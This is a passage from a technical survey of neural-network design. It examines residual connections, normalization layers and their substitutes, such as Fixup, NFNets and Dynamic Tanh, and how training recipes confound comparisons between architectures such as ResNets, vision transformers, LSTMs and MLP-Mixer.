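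Another argument for removing residual connections is that they prevent networks from making full use of their depth, because early features keep reappearing in later layers. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) addresses this concern by replacing standard attention with a version whose attention matrix must be orthogonal.

*Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) shows that feed-forward layers with and without a residual connection generally compute different functions at equal width. A layer without the connection can make up for this with one extra hidden unit for each number in its input. Since the hidden layer is often four times as wide as the input, this adds about 25% to its width to replace an addition that takes almost no computation.

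### Changes to the residual path in large models

Developers of large models have given layers more ways to pass information directly to later ones. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single running sum of a standard residual network with several parallel streams. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as input and adds its output to all of them, and a small learned matrix mixes the streams between layers.

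That matrix replaces I in the gradient's product, and nothing forces it to stay close to I. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested hyper-connections in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the product of the mixing matrices amplified some signals up to 3,000-fold. A gain of 10% per layer would reach that level after 84 layers. Learned matrices cause less trouble in shallower networks. Kaiming He and colleagues had put them on all the shortcuts of a 34-layer ResNet, and its error fell slightly.

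Xie and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring every mixing matrix to have no negative entries, with each row and column adding up to 1. Such a matrix keeps the average across streams unchanged, and so does the product of any number of them. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. In preliminary tests, hyper-connections reduced loss by a modest 0.027, of which the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022. *xHC* (2026) credits the constraint with making four streams practical in large-scale training.

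The Kimi team at Moonshot changed the sum itself. In a standard transformer every earlier layer's output enters the sum with the same weight, so each one's share shrinks as the network gets deeper. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how the team replaced the sum with attention over earlier layers, a method called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

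aₗ = Σ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the output of an earlier layer i, and v₀ is the token's initial vector. The weights αₗ,ᵢ add up to 1 and depend on how well each output matches layer l's learned query. If all the weights are equal, aₗ is the average of the earlier outputs, which has the same effect as the ordinary sum because each layer normalizes its input. Attention Residuals therefore keep the direct route from early layers to late ones, and the weights control how much each layer uses it.

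Storing every layer's output takes memory. To save memory, another version of the method adds up the outputs within each group of layers and attends to the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version in an 80-billion-parameter model, with four transformer blocks per group. According to the paper, a naive version of the full method would triple the memory needed for values saved during training, though recalculating some of those values avoids this.

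Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the weights in deeper layers became nearly uniform, which makes the method behave more like a plain sum. Their version attends instead to the change each layer makes, and they report perplexity improvements of 1.7% to 8.2% in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. They describe the original method as attending to accumulated sums, but the formula in *Depth Memory* already uses individual outputs, so their baseline may differ from the Kimi team's design.

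### Substitutes and their price

Very deep networks need some way to keep signals and gradients distinguishable from one layer to the next. Without one, extra layers made plain convolutional networks worse, and a 36-block transformer barely learned. Not every use of compute depends on this, since networks can also grow wider.

The residual connection meets that condition with the least overhead of any known method. It adds no parameters and almost no computation, needs no special optimizer, and keeps working however much the parameters change during training. Methods that rely on initial parameter values or modified activation functions can replace it, but they have required more training steps or an optimizer that uses more computation, or have lost some accuracy. In transformers, the clearest estimate of the compute it saves is the factor of five found by Bobby He and colleagues. If compute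 budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, that saving equals about 14 months of growth.

The factor could be much larger for today's models. The language models trained without residual connections were small, and no one has measured how their loss scales with compute. Greater depth has also repeatedly made such models harder to train, and a current model like Kimi K3 has 93 layers. The recent changes to residual paths suggest that the exact form of the sum matters less than a stable direct route through the network. Highway networks already had such a route in 2015, so if nobody had invented ResNets, researchers could have continued with gates, which need some extra parameters.

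## Normalization and the networks trained without it

Residual connections make deep networks easier to train, but they can also make the variance of the signal grow exponentially with depth. With the usual random initialization, each block's output F(x) varies about as much as its input x, so adding the two roughly doubles the variance. After 50 blocks, the variance would be about 10^15 times larger. The first ResNets avoided this by using batch normalization, and nearly every large network since has included some kind of normalization. Since 2019, however, several groups have trained competitive networks without it.

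### What each method averages

Normalization layers mostly share one formula:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Each method computes the mean μ and variance σ² over a different set of values inside the network. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the learned parameters γ and β let the network restore any useful scale and offset.

Batch normalization takes one channel, meaning one of the features a layer computes, and averages it over every example in the batch and every position in the image. Layer normalization, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton's *Layer Normalization* (2016), takes a single token and averages over all its channels. RMSNorm also works on one token but skips the mean:

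y = γx/√(mean(x²) + ε)

For a token with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, layer normalization subtracts 3 and divides by 1.87, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and gives 0.28, 0.57, 0.85 and 1.70.

With batch normalization, the result for one example depends on the others in its batch. This works badly when batches are small, and it can let a network exploit information leaked from other examples. Language models therefore use layer normalization or RMSNorm, which normalize each token separately.

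*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, proposed that layer normalization works by rescaling values rather than by centring them. Later results support this. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) found that RMSNorm and layer normalization gave losses within 0.7% of each other in small language models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RMSNorm is 5–10% faster, and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use it.

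### The fourteenfold speedup

In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy added their method to Inception, a leading image network of the time, and counted the training steps the modified network needed to match the original's best ImageNet accuracy.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
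| With a new recipe and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With the same recipe and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The well-known claim of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The network in the third row also used five times the learning rate, lowered that rate sooner, removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large parameters and distorted the training images less. Some of the extra speed depended on normalization, because the original network's parameters overflowed at the higher learning rate. But Ioffe and Szegedy report no test of the other changes on the original network, so the 14-fold figure measures the combined effect of normalization and those changes.

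Besides saving training steps, normalization let Ioffe and Szegedy train a network with sigmoid activations, the function used in an LSTM's gates. The network reached 69.8% accuracy with normalization, but without it never did better than guessing among the 1,000 classes.

### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speedup to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Every update to the early layers changes the inputs to later layers, which have to keep readjusting. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make the later layers' task more stable.

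Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after each batch normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, so that the later layers' inputs shifted more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and much better than the unnormalized one. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

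"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. By this measure, batch normalization often increased internal covariate shift.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" attributes the method's benefit to a smoother loss. An optimizer can safely take a large step only if the gradient stays similar along the way. Early in training, the normalized network's gradients were more predictable in this sense by nearly two orders of magnitude. Dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value, worked about as well as dividing by the standard deviation, even though it made the distributions of layer inputs shift more.

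The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for the mid-sized image network tested. The case for smoothness is less complete, because a smoother loss could result from something simpler, such as control over the size of the values. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes that normalization helps by separating the length of a layer's parameter vector from its direction. If every parameter in a layer doubles, the normalized output stays the same and the gradient halves, so growth in the parameters slows further updates.

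If normalization worked by stabilizing distributions, a substitute would have to keep measuring and correcting them. If it helps by controlling size and keeping gradients predictable, carefully chosen starting values or limits on updates might be enough.

### Smaller starting values

Fixup, from Zhang, Dauphin and Ma's *Fixup Initialization* (2019), changes mainly the starting values. In a network with L residual branches of m layers each, it multiplies the usual starting parameters in each branch by

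L^(−1/(2m−2))

and sets the last layer of each branch to zero. ResNet-50 has 16 branches of three layers, so the factor is 16^(−1/4), or one half. The reasoning is that an update to any branch moves the network's output in much the same direction, so each branch should contribute only about 1/L of the total change. Fixup also adds a few single-number offsets and multipliers, which the network learns.

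With these changes, a 10,000-layer network trained at batch normalization's usual learning rate and matched its accuracy after one pass through CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 did worse with Fixup than with batch normalization, but the cause was overfitting:

| ResNet-50 | Test error |
|---|---|
| No normalization, standard starting values | 31.5% |
| Fixup | 27.6% |
| Fixup with Mixup | 24.0% |
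| Batch normalization | 23.6% |
| Batch normalization with Mixup | 23.3% |

Batch normalization also acts as a regularizer, because the statistics of each random batch differ a little and this noise makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Fixup lacks this noise, so it needed mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. In a translation transformer that already used strong dropout, Fixup matched layer normalization, and both scored 29.3 on English–German.

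Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the supposed benefits of normalization is unique to it. In later tests on vision transformers, however, Fixup reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.1% for layer normalization, and needed a much lower learning rate to avoid diverging. Fixup gives the network good starting values, but these don't prevent its internal values from growing later in training.

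### Replacing each benefit separately

*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) lists four benefits of batch normalization and gives a replacement for each. The resulting image networks are called NFNets (normalizer-free networks).

The first benefit is that normalization keeps residual branches small compared with the direct path. NFNets do this with fixed numbers:

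hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αfᵢ(hᵢ/βᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the input to block i, and the branch fᵢ initially preserves the variance of its input. With α = 0.2, each block adds 0.04 to the variance, so a variance of 1 grows to 2 after 25 blocks. The divisor βᵢ is the standard deviation calculated from this rule, about 1.41 after those 25 blocks, whereas normalization would divide by a measured standard deviation.

Batch normalization also prevents values from drifting away from zero. ReLU's outputs are never negative, so even unrelated images produce increasingly similar values in deeper layers. NFNets counter this by normalizing each unit's incoming parameters, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, instead of normalizing the values passing through the network. They use dropout and similar methods for the regularization that batch normalization would otherwise provide.

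The fourth benefit is stable training with large batches and high learning rates. An earlier design with the first three replacements did worse than batch-normalized networks on batches of 4,096 images and failed to train with strong image distortions. Brock and colleagues solved this with adaptive gradient clipping, which compares the gradient Gᵢ for each unit with that unit's parameters Wᵢ:

If ‖Gᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖ > λ, replace Gᵢ with λ(‖Wᵢ‖/‖Gᵢ‖)Gᵢ

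With λ = 0.01, no unit's gradient can be longer than 1% of the length of its parameter vector. The threshold needs tuning because the best value depends on the batch size, and possibly on the optimizer and learning rate.

The largest NFNet reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for a model trained without extra data. Batch-normalized versions of the same designs were slightly less accurate and 20–40% slower to train, and two of the larger ones were unstable. Brock and colleagues suspected that low-precision arithmetic caused the instability.

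"High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization" reports that a smaller NFNet matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 while training 8.7 times faster. Most of that speedup can't come from removing normalization, which saved at most 40%. The two networks use nearly the same number of operations per image (35.5 and 37.0 billion), but the NFNet groups them into larger blocks that the chips run more efficiently.

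### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a much simpler replacement by plotting layer normalization's outputs against its inputs in trained transformers. For any one token, the plot is a straight line, which is steeper for tokens whose values vary less. Across all tokens, the points in deeper layers formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay on the nearly straight middle part, and normalization squashed the few extreme values.

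The tanh function has this shape, so Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Each DyT layer learns a single number, α, that sets how strongly it squashes large values, and it calculates no means or variances. On ImageNet, the larger of two vision transformers scored 83.6% with DyT and 83.1% with layer normalization. In image generation, DyT did slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the largest.

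For language, they trained LLaMA models on 200 billion tokens each:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Best starting α (attention / elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 29 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 13 billion | 15 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 / 0.15 |
| 34 billion | 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 / 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 / 0.05 |

These are the best results for any replacement at large scale, and the largest model took about 8×10^22 FLOP to train. But the two models that tied with RMSNorm were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule's 20 or so, so a gap could still appear with longer training.

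The language models also needed tuning that the vision models did not. Zhu and colleagues chose the starting α for each model size by training on 30 billion tokens per setting, 15% of the full run. The best value depended mostly on the network's width, so developers could narrow the search with smaller models.

DyT still does part of what normalization does. During training, α rose and fell with 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, the factor normalization would have calculated. The squashing by tanh was also essential. Without it, one vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged. DyT isn't a universal substitute, because it had trouble replacing batch normalization in ResNets.

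### Which squashing functions work

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues tried many functions in place of tanh. The best ones were centred near zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. A straight line made training diverge, but one cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as layer normalization. The exact curve therefore matters much less than the limit on large values.

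Their best function, Derf, uses the error function erf, an S-shaped curve a little steeper than tanh:

Derf(x) = γ erf(αx + s) + β

It scored 82.8% in the same test and also beat layer normalization on image generation, speech and DNA. In a language model with 124 million parameters, it only matched layer normalization. Both had a loss of 2.94, while DyT had 2.97.

Imitating normalization more closely did not improve results. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a different function, based on an inverse square root, that treats extreme values more like layer normalization does. A function of that type scored 82.3% in Chen and colleagues' search, below both erf and tanh.

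Chen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested fitted their training data worse with Derf or DyT than with normalization. They attribute Derf's advantage to less overfitting, because it applies the same few learned numbers to every input. Less overfitting helps a vision model that trains on the same images hundreds of times much more than it helps a large language model, which trains on most of its text only once or a few times. With so little repetition, a worse fit to the training data usually means worse predictions on new text too.

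### Failures in language models

In Verma's experiments, DyT went from helping to hurting as the training data increased. With 64 million parameters and 1 million training tokens, an ordinary transformer memorised its data, and DyT lowered the loss on new text by 27%. With 118 million tokens, DyT raised the loss by 19%. It also raised the loss by 10% to 28% in four larger models trained on that much data.

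In models with Llama-style components, the loss never fell below its starting value in two of six DyT runs. The likely cause was SwiGLU, which multiplies two values and can produce numbers large enough to reach the flat part of tanh. When a GeLU-based layer replaced SwiGLU, all three test runs trained.

Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained models with 1 billion parameters using two optimizers, and measured the loss after 1,000 steps:

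| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |

Muon improved the other two models but made Derf worse. Derf's parameters grew about twice as fast under Muon, which pushed 83% of the values in one late layer onto the flat ends of erf, compared with 10% under AdamW. On those flat ends, inputs of 10 and 100 give the same output. The run never crashed, and Derf was only 0.13 behind RMSNorm after 100 steps, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a short trial.

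Lowering the starting α from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80% of Derf's deficit. Dividing part of the input by a running estimate of its standard deviation removed 84%, but this reintroduces a form of normalization.

Neither study refutes the LLaMA results, because Abouzeid's models saw only about one token per parameter and Verma's datasets never had more than two. Abouzeid also initialized DyT's α at 0.5 and 0.3, while Zhu and colleagues had found 1.0 and 0.5 best for networks of that width. Verma found that a higher α reduced DyT's disadvantage on the larger dataset, so some of the damage comes from poor settings. But RMSNorm needed no adjustment, because it measures each token's scale afresh. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) reports a related weakness in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where DyT let the variance grow sharply at higher learning rates. The paper proposes a modified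 tanh layer that keeps the variance much smaller.

### Removing normalization after training

A trained network depends on normalization much less than one still in training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) started with a trained model about the size of GPT-2 and gradually replaced all 25 of its normalization layers with fixed scaling over a further 1.3 billion tokens of training. The loss rose by only 0.009. A model trained from scratch with a substitute for normalization had a loss 0.11 higher than the converted one.

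The last normalization layer, just before the output, is the hardest to remove. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also phases normalization out during training and explains that this layer fixes the scale of the model's output scores. Without it, a model can lower its loss by making all its scores larger, which makes it more confident without changing which token it ranks first. The main version of the method therefore keeps this normalization layer.

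### Why large models keep normalization

All the successful replacements control the size of activations, parameters or updates, and removing that control made training diverge or forced a lower learning rate. Very deep or large networks probably need this control to train, but normalization layers are only one of several ways to provide it. In smaller networks the control may only save compute, since the original Inception reached 72.2% accuracy without batch normalization.

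Developers of large models have been adding normalization in new places. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, for example, both use query-key normalization. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so if training doubles the size of both, the scores quadruple, and each token may end up attending to just one other. Normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them prevents this. If each query and key has 128 numbers, the usual attention score can't exceed √128, or about 11, before any learned scaling.

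Problems of scale can also appear late in training and only in larger models. *Parcae* (2026) describes language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Models with up to 770 million parameters trained without trouble. The 1.3-billion-parameter model looked stable for 150,000 steps before its internal values exploded and its loss spiked. Adding normalization to the prelude, the part of the network before the repeated layers, allowed a stable run.

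Removing normalization would save little by comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' test on a single chip, replacing RMSNorm with DyT cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model by 8%. The saving could be larger when several chips share each layer, because they must then exchange measurements to compute RMSNorm. Even so, a developer would risk a failed run, or a costly search for the right α, to save perhaps a tenth of the training time.

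The replacements are weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had invented batch normalization in 2015. Fixup needs only arithmetic that was available then, but Brock and colleagues designed NFNets by studying what batch normalization did, and Zhu and colleagues found DyT by plotting how trained normalization layers behaved.

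## Separating architecture from training recipe

The fourteenfold speedup that Ioffe and Szegedy reported came from combining batch normalization with a new training recipe (everything about training other than the architecture). Comparisons of whole architectures often mix the two also. Researchers usually train a new architecture with an up-to-date recipe, then compare its score with one that an older network got years earlier with an older recipe. If the new network scores higher, the recipe may account for some or all of the difference. Bello, Fedus and colleagues point out in *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) that important changes to training often arrive alongside a new architecture and get less publicity.

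### Two networks and two recipes

Researchers can separate the effects of architecture and training recipe by training both architectures with both recipes. If the new architecture has about the same lead with either recipe, that lead is a fair measure of its benefit. If the lead changes a lot, how the architectures compare depends on the recipe.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) made this comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters. They put significant effort into tuning a recipe for each network, but used the same batch size and 300 passes through the training images for both.

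| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

With the ResNet's recipe, ResNet-50 was 0.3 points more accurate than the transformer, DeiT-S; with the transformer's recipe, DeiT-S led by 1.2 points. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 100 runs of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, so chance might explain the ResNet's lead but not the transformer's. On a second set of test images, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with the ResNet's.

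The standard published score for ResNet-50 was 76.1%, while DeiT-S originally scored 79.8%, a gap of 3.7 points. Training ResNet-50 with DeiT's original recipe raises its score to 78.4%, so the recipe accounts for 2.3 of those points. Tuning the recipe for each network shrinks the gap to 0.5 points.

### What ResNets gained from the recipe alone

Wightman and colleagues' longest training recipe raised the accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4%. Some of this gain came from extra compute, because the network made 600 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. But their shortest recipe reached 78.1% with 100 passes over smaller images (160×160 pixels instead of 224×224). A convolutional network's compute is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so that run used about 57% as much compute as the original recipe. It Scored 2 points higher, so the new recipe itself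 has a compute-equivalent gain of at least about 1.8.

Bello and colleagues added changes one at a time to a 200-layer ResNet. Training changes alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%, so the training recipe accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

The contribution of each step is harder to determine. Training for 350 passes instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted until later steps added more regularization. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered accuracy by another 0.3 points. Reducing weight decay then raised it by 1.5 points, but in a separate test, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the network had no other regularization. The measured gain from each step therefore depends on the order in which researchers made the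 changes.

### Retuned LSTMs

Language researchers had run into the same problem by 2017. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs that had beaten it in published results. One was the recurrent highway network. The other was a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the split of parameters for each design, within the same total number of parameters. These are the perplexities on Penn Treebank for models with about 24 million parameters:

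| | Published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. It had the most room to improve because its published score dated from 2014, while the developers of the newer designs had already tuned them with later methods. The LSTM's lead was larger on WikiText-2, where it scored 65.9, compared with 69.8 for the searched cell and 75.6 for the highway network. The automated search had selected that cell for its performance on Penn Treebank, which may explain why the cell did worse on other text.

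Tuning doesn't explain all of the LSTM's 20-point improvement. The 2014 model used separate tables of word vectors for its input and output, while the retuned one shared a single table. Without sharing, the retuned LSTM scored 63.2, still 15 points better than the old result. The retuned model also had four layers instead of two, but a two-layer version reached 59.6.

All three designs are gated recurrent networks, so this experiment doesn't test whether attention was necessary. It does show how far a published LSTM score could fall below what the design can achieve. The datasets were also tiny. Merity (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, agreed that well-tuned LSTMs could beat more complex designs, but noted that earlier attempts to repeat this on larger datasets had failed.

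### Changes to the transformer in a common codebase

Many proposed improvements to the transformer also stop working outside the experiment that introduced them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of variants in one codebase and trained each on about 34 billion tokens of web text with nearly the same recipe. They matched each variant to a standard 223-million-parameter transformer in either parameter count or number of operations, and found that most of the changes did not help.

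The modifications that improved performance were mostly small, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm, which lowered it to 1.821. Others added parameters, as mixture-of-experts does, or made the model slower. Several of the more ambitious successes were first developed in the codebase used for the tests, which suggests that a published gain can depend on details of the implementation. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures, because Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

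Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes, most of them newer, in a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama-style model. (Their stated total of 20 includes the unmodified baseline.) They measured average accuracy on 12 question-answering and reasoning tests. Three baseline runs averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

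With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found only two improvements. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which normalizes before each attention layer and after each feed-forward layer, gained 0.7 points but then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

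The 3-billion-parameter results are more favourable to the modifications than the paper's title suggests. Seven changes that had scored at least slightly above the baseline in the smaller model, including query-key normalization, also beat the larger baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the larger baseline was a single run, and if it scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are.

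The same experiments show that comparing architectures by loss can be misleading. One version of attention used a sigmoid in place of the softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to one. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline, but it scored 16 points lower on the tests.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Two-by-two comparisons treat an architecture as a single unit. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) instead changed a ResNet-50 one step at a time toward Swin-T, a vision transformer whose attention covers small windows of the image. They never added attention, so the resulting network, ConvNeXt, was still convolutional.

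| Change, added to those above it | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its old recipe | 76.1% |
| Recipe used for vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks at each resolution | 79.4% |
| Input cut into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that each process one channel, and more channels | 80.5% |
| Hidden layers four times as wide as the block's input | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
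| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| One normalization layer per block, then layer normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | *81.3%* |

The training recipe accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and ordinary design choices accounted for the rest. The finished network beats Swin-T by 0.7 points with about as many operations per image, which shows that the transformer's lead over the ResNet didn't depend on attention. It doesn't show that convolution is better, because Liu and colleagues kept the steps that worked on this benchmark and didn't search for similar improvements to Swin-T. The two designs also scored similarly in larger models trained first on 14 million images, where the large ConvNeXt reached 87.5% and the large Swin 87.3%.

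Like attention, the single-channel filters take weighted sums over positions, while other layers mix the channels. But the filters use the same weights for every image, whereas attention computes new ones from the content.

Liu and colleagues note that researchers had already studied each of these changes in convolutional networks, but had not combined them. Liu's team chose which ones to combine by copying vision transformers. The parts of a functional substitute for the transformer therefore existed before 2020, but researchers needed the transformer's example to put them together.

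### Convolution, attention and fixed mixing at scale

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether vision transformers pull ahead of convolutional networks given enough data and compute, as many researchers expected. The team trained NFNets, convolutional networks designed to train without normalization, on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

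| Network | Estimated TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With an extra technique in the final stage of training, the NFNet reached 90.4%. The three vision transformers' accuracies come from earlier papers, which used a slightly smaller version of the image collection. The two kinds of network are close enough in compute that a change of chip can reverse their order. On the older TPU-v3, Smith and colleagues put the NFNet's compute at about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, evidently meaning thousands), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

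Convolution may not be necessary either. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. Mixer cuts an image into patches and arranges their values in a table, with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. One MLP processes every column, combining information from different patches, and another processes every row, combining the channels within a patch. Unlike attention weights, the weights that combine patches are the same for every image. Mixer keeps residual connections and layer normalization.

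Tolstikhin and colleagues list results for several networks that trained on the same 300 million images before ImageNet:

| Network | How it combines positions | Accuracy | TPU-v3 core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F4+ | Convolution | 89.2% | 1,860 |
| ViT-H/14 | Attention | 88.55% | 2,300 |
| Mixer-H/14 | Fixed learned weights | 87.94% | 1,010 |
| BiT, a large ResNet | Convolution | 87.54% | 9,900 |

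The two convolutional networks differ far more from each other than the NFNet differs from the transformer. A study comparing convolution with attention would have found a large advantage for attention if it used BiT, but none if it used the NFNet. Combining the two operations may still help a little. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 89.77% for a hybrid of convolution and attention trained with resources similar to NFNet-F4+'s, and 90.88% for its largest model, which used a larger dataset.

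Mixer did worse with less data. When trained on ImageNet alone, a mid-sized version scored 76.4%, about 3 points behind a vision transformer of similar size. The two models reached nearly the same training loss, so Mixer had overfitted more. Attention helped here, but more images could largely make up for its absence.

Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) provides a test of that definition. Its MLPs have residual connections and layer normalization, so gradients should be stable. But they take in each image as one long list of numbers, so they would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

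A plain MLP needs many parameters and a lot of training data. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so connecting them to a layer of 1,024 units takes 12.6 million parameters. The large Mixer needs only about 0.8 million to process a 16×16 patch, and it reuses them for every patch. The plain MLP also needs more data because it has to learn separately what a dog's ear looks like in each part of the image.

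The MLPs improved steadily with scale. After training on about 12 million images, the best one reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 57.9% on ImageNet with corrected labels. The large Mixer, trained on the same image collection, reached 87.9% on those labels. The comparison is uneven because Bachmann and colleagues used small images and ran every experiment on a single GPU. They take their results as evidence that scale can compensate for the structure MLPs lack, which is convincing for CIFAR-10 but not yet for ImageNet. Convolution, attention and Mixer all reuse parameters across an image, and any definition of a sensible vision architecture should probably include that reuse.

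### Why text is less forgiving than images

Convolutional networks are more similar to transformers than LSTMs are. They keep separate values for every part of the image, rather than a fixed-size state like an LSTM's, so a later layer can still use any of them. They also process all positions in parallel, which avoids the LSTM's step-by-step training.

Images and text also call for different ways of combining positions. Image models can rely largely on filters that combine nearby locations in the same way each time, and Liu and colleagues gained nothing from filters larger than 7×7. In text, the relevant earlier word may be anywhere, and a model can identify it only from the content.

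Narang and colleagues tested this difference directly by replacing self-attention, which is attention within a single text, with other ways of combining tokens. They measured loss on web text and the quality of English–German translation, for which higher scores are better.

| Method of combining tokens | Loss | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 1.838 | 26.62 |
| Fixed learned weights | 2.009 | 26.44 |
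| Convolution with fixed filters | 1.989 | 24.73 |
| Convolution with filters computed from the current token | 2.047 | 17.03 |

Fixed weights were almost as good as attention for translating single sentences but much worse for general text. The translation result probably overstates how well they work, since the model could presumably still use attention to look up words in the source sentence. The convolution with computed filters is more flexible than the one with fixed filters, so its very low score suggests that the shared training recipe didn't suit it. Even so, no replacement for self-attention came close to matching it on web text, while in vision, Mixer came within a point of a transformer.

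However, the contrast between vision and language is smaller than it seemed in 2020. Like ConvNeXt in vision, Danieli and colleagues' ParaLSTM placed an old operation inside a modern framework with a modern recipe, and it predicted text about as well as a transformer. Recurrent networks remained weak at retrieving exact details, a weakness that matters less for recognising images.

### No recipe is neutral

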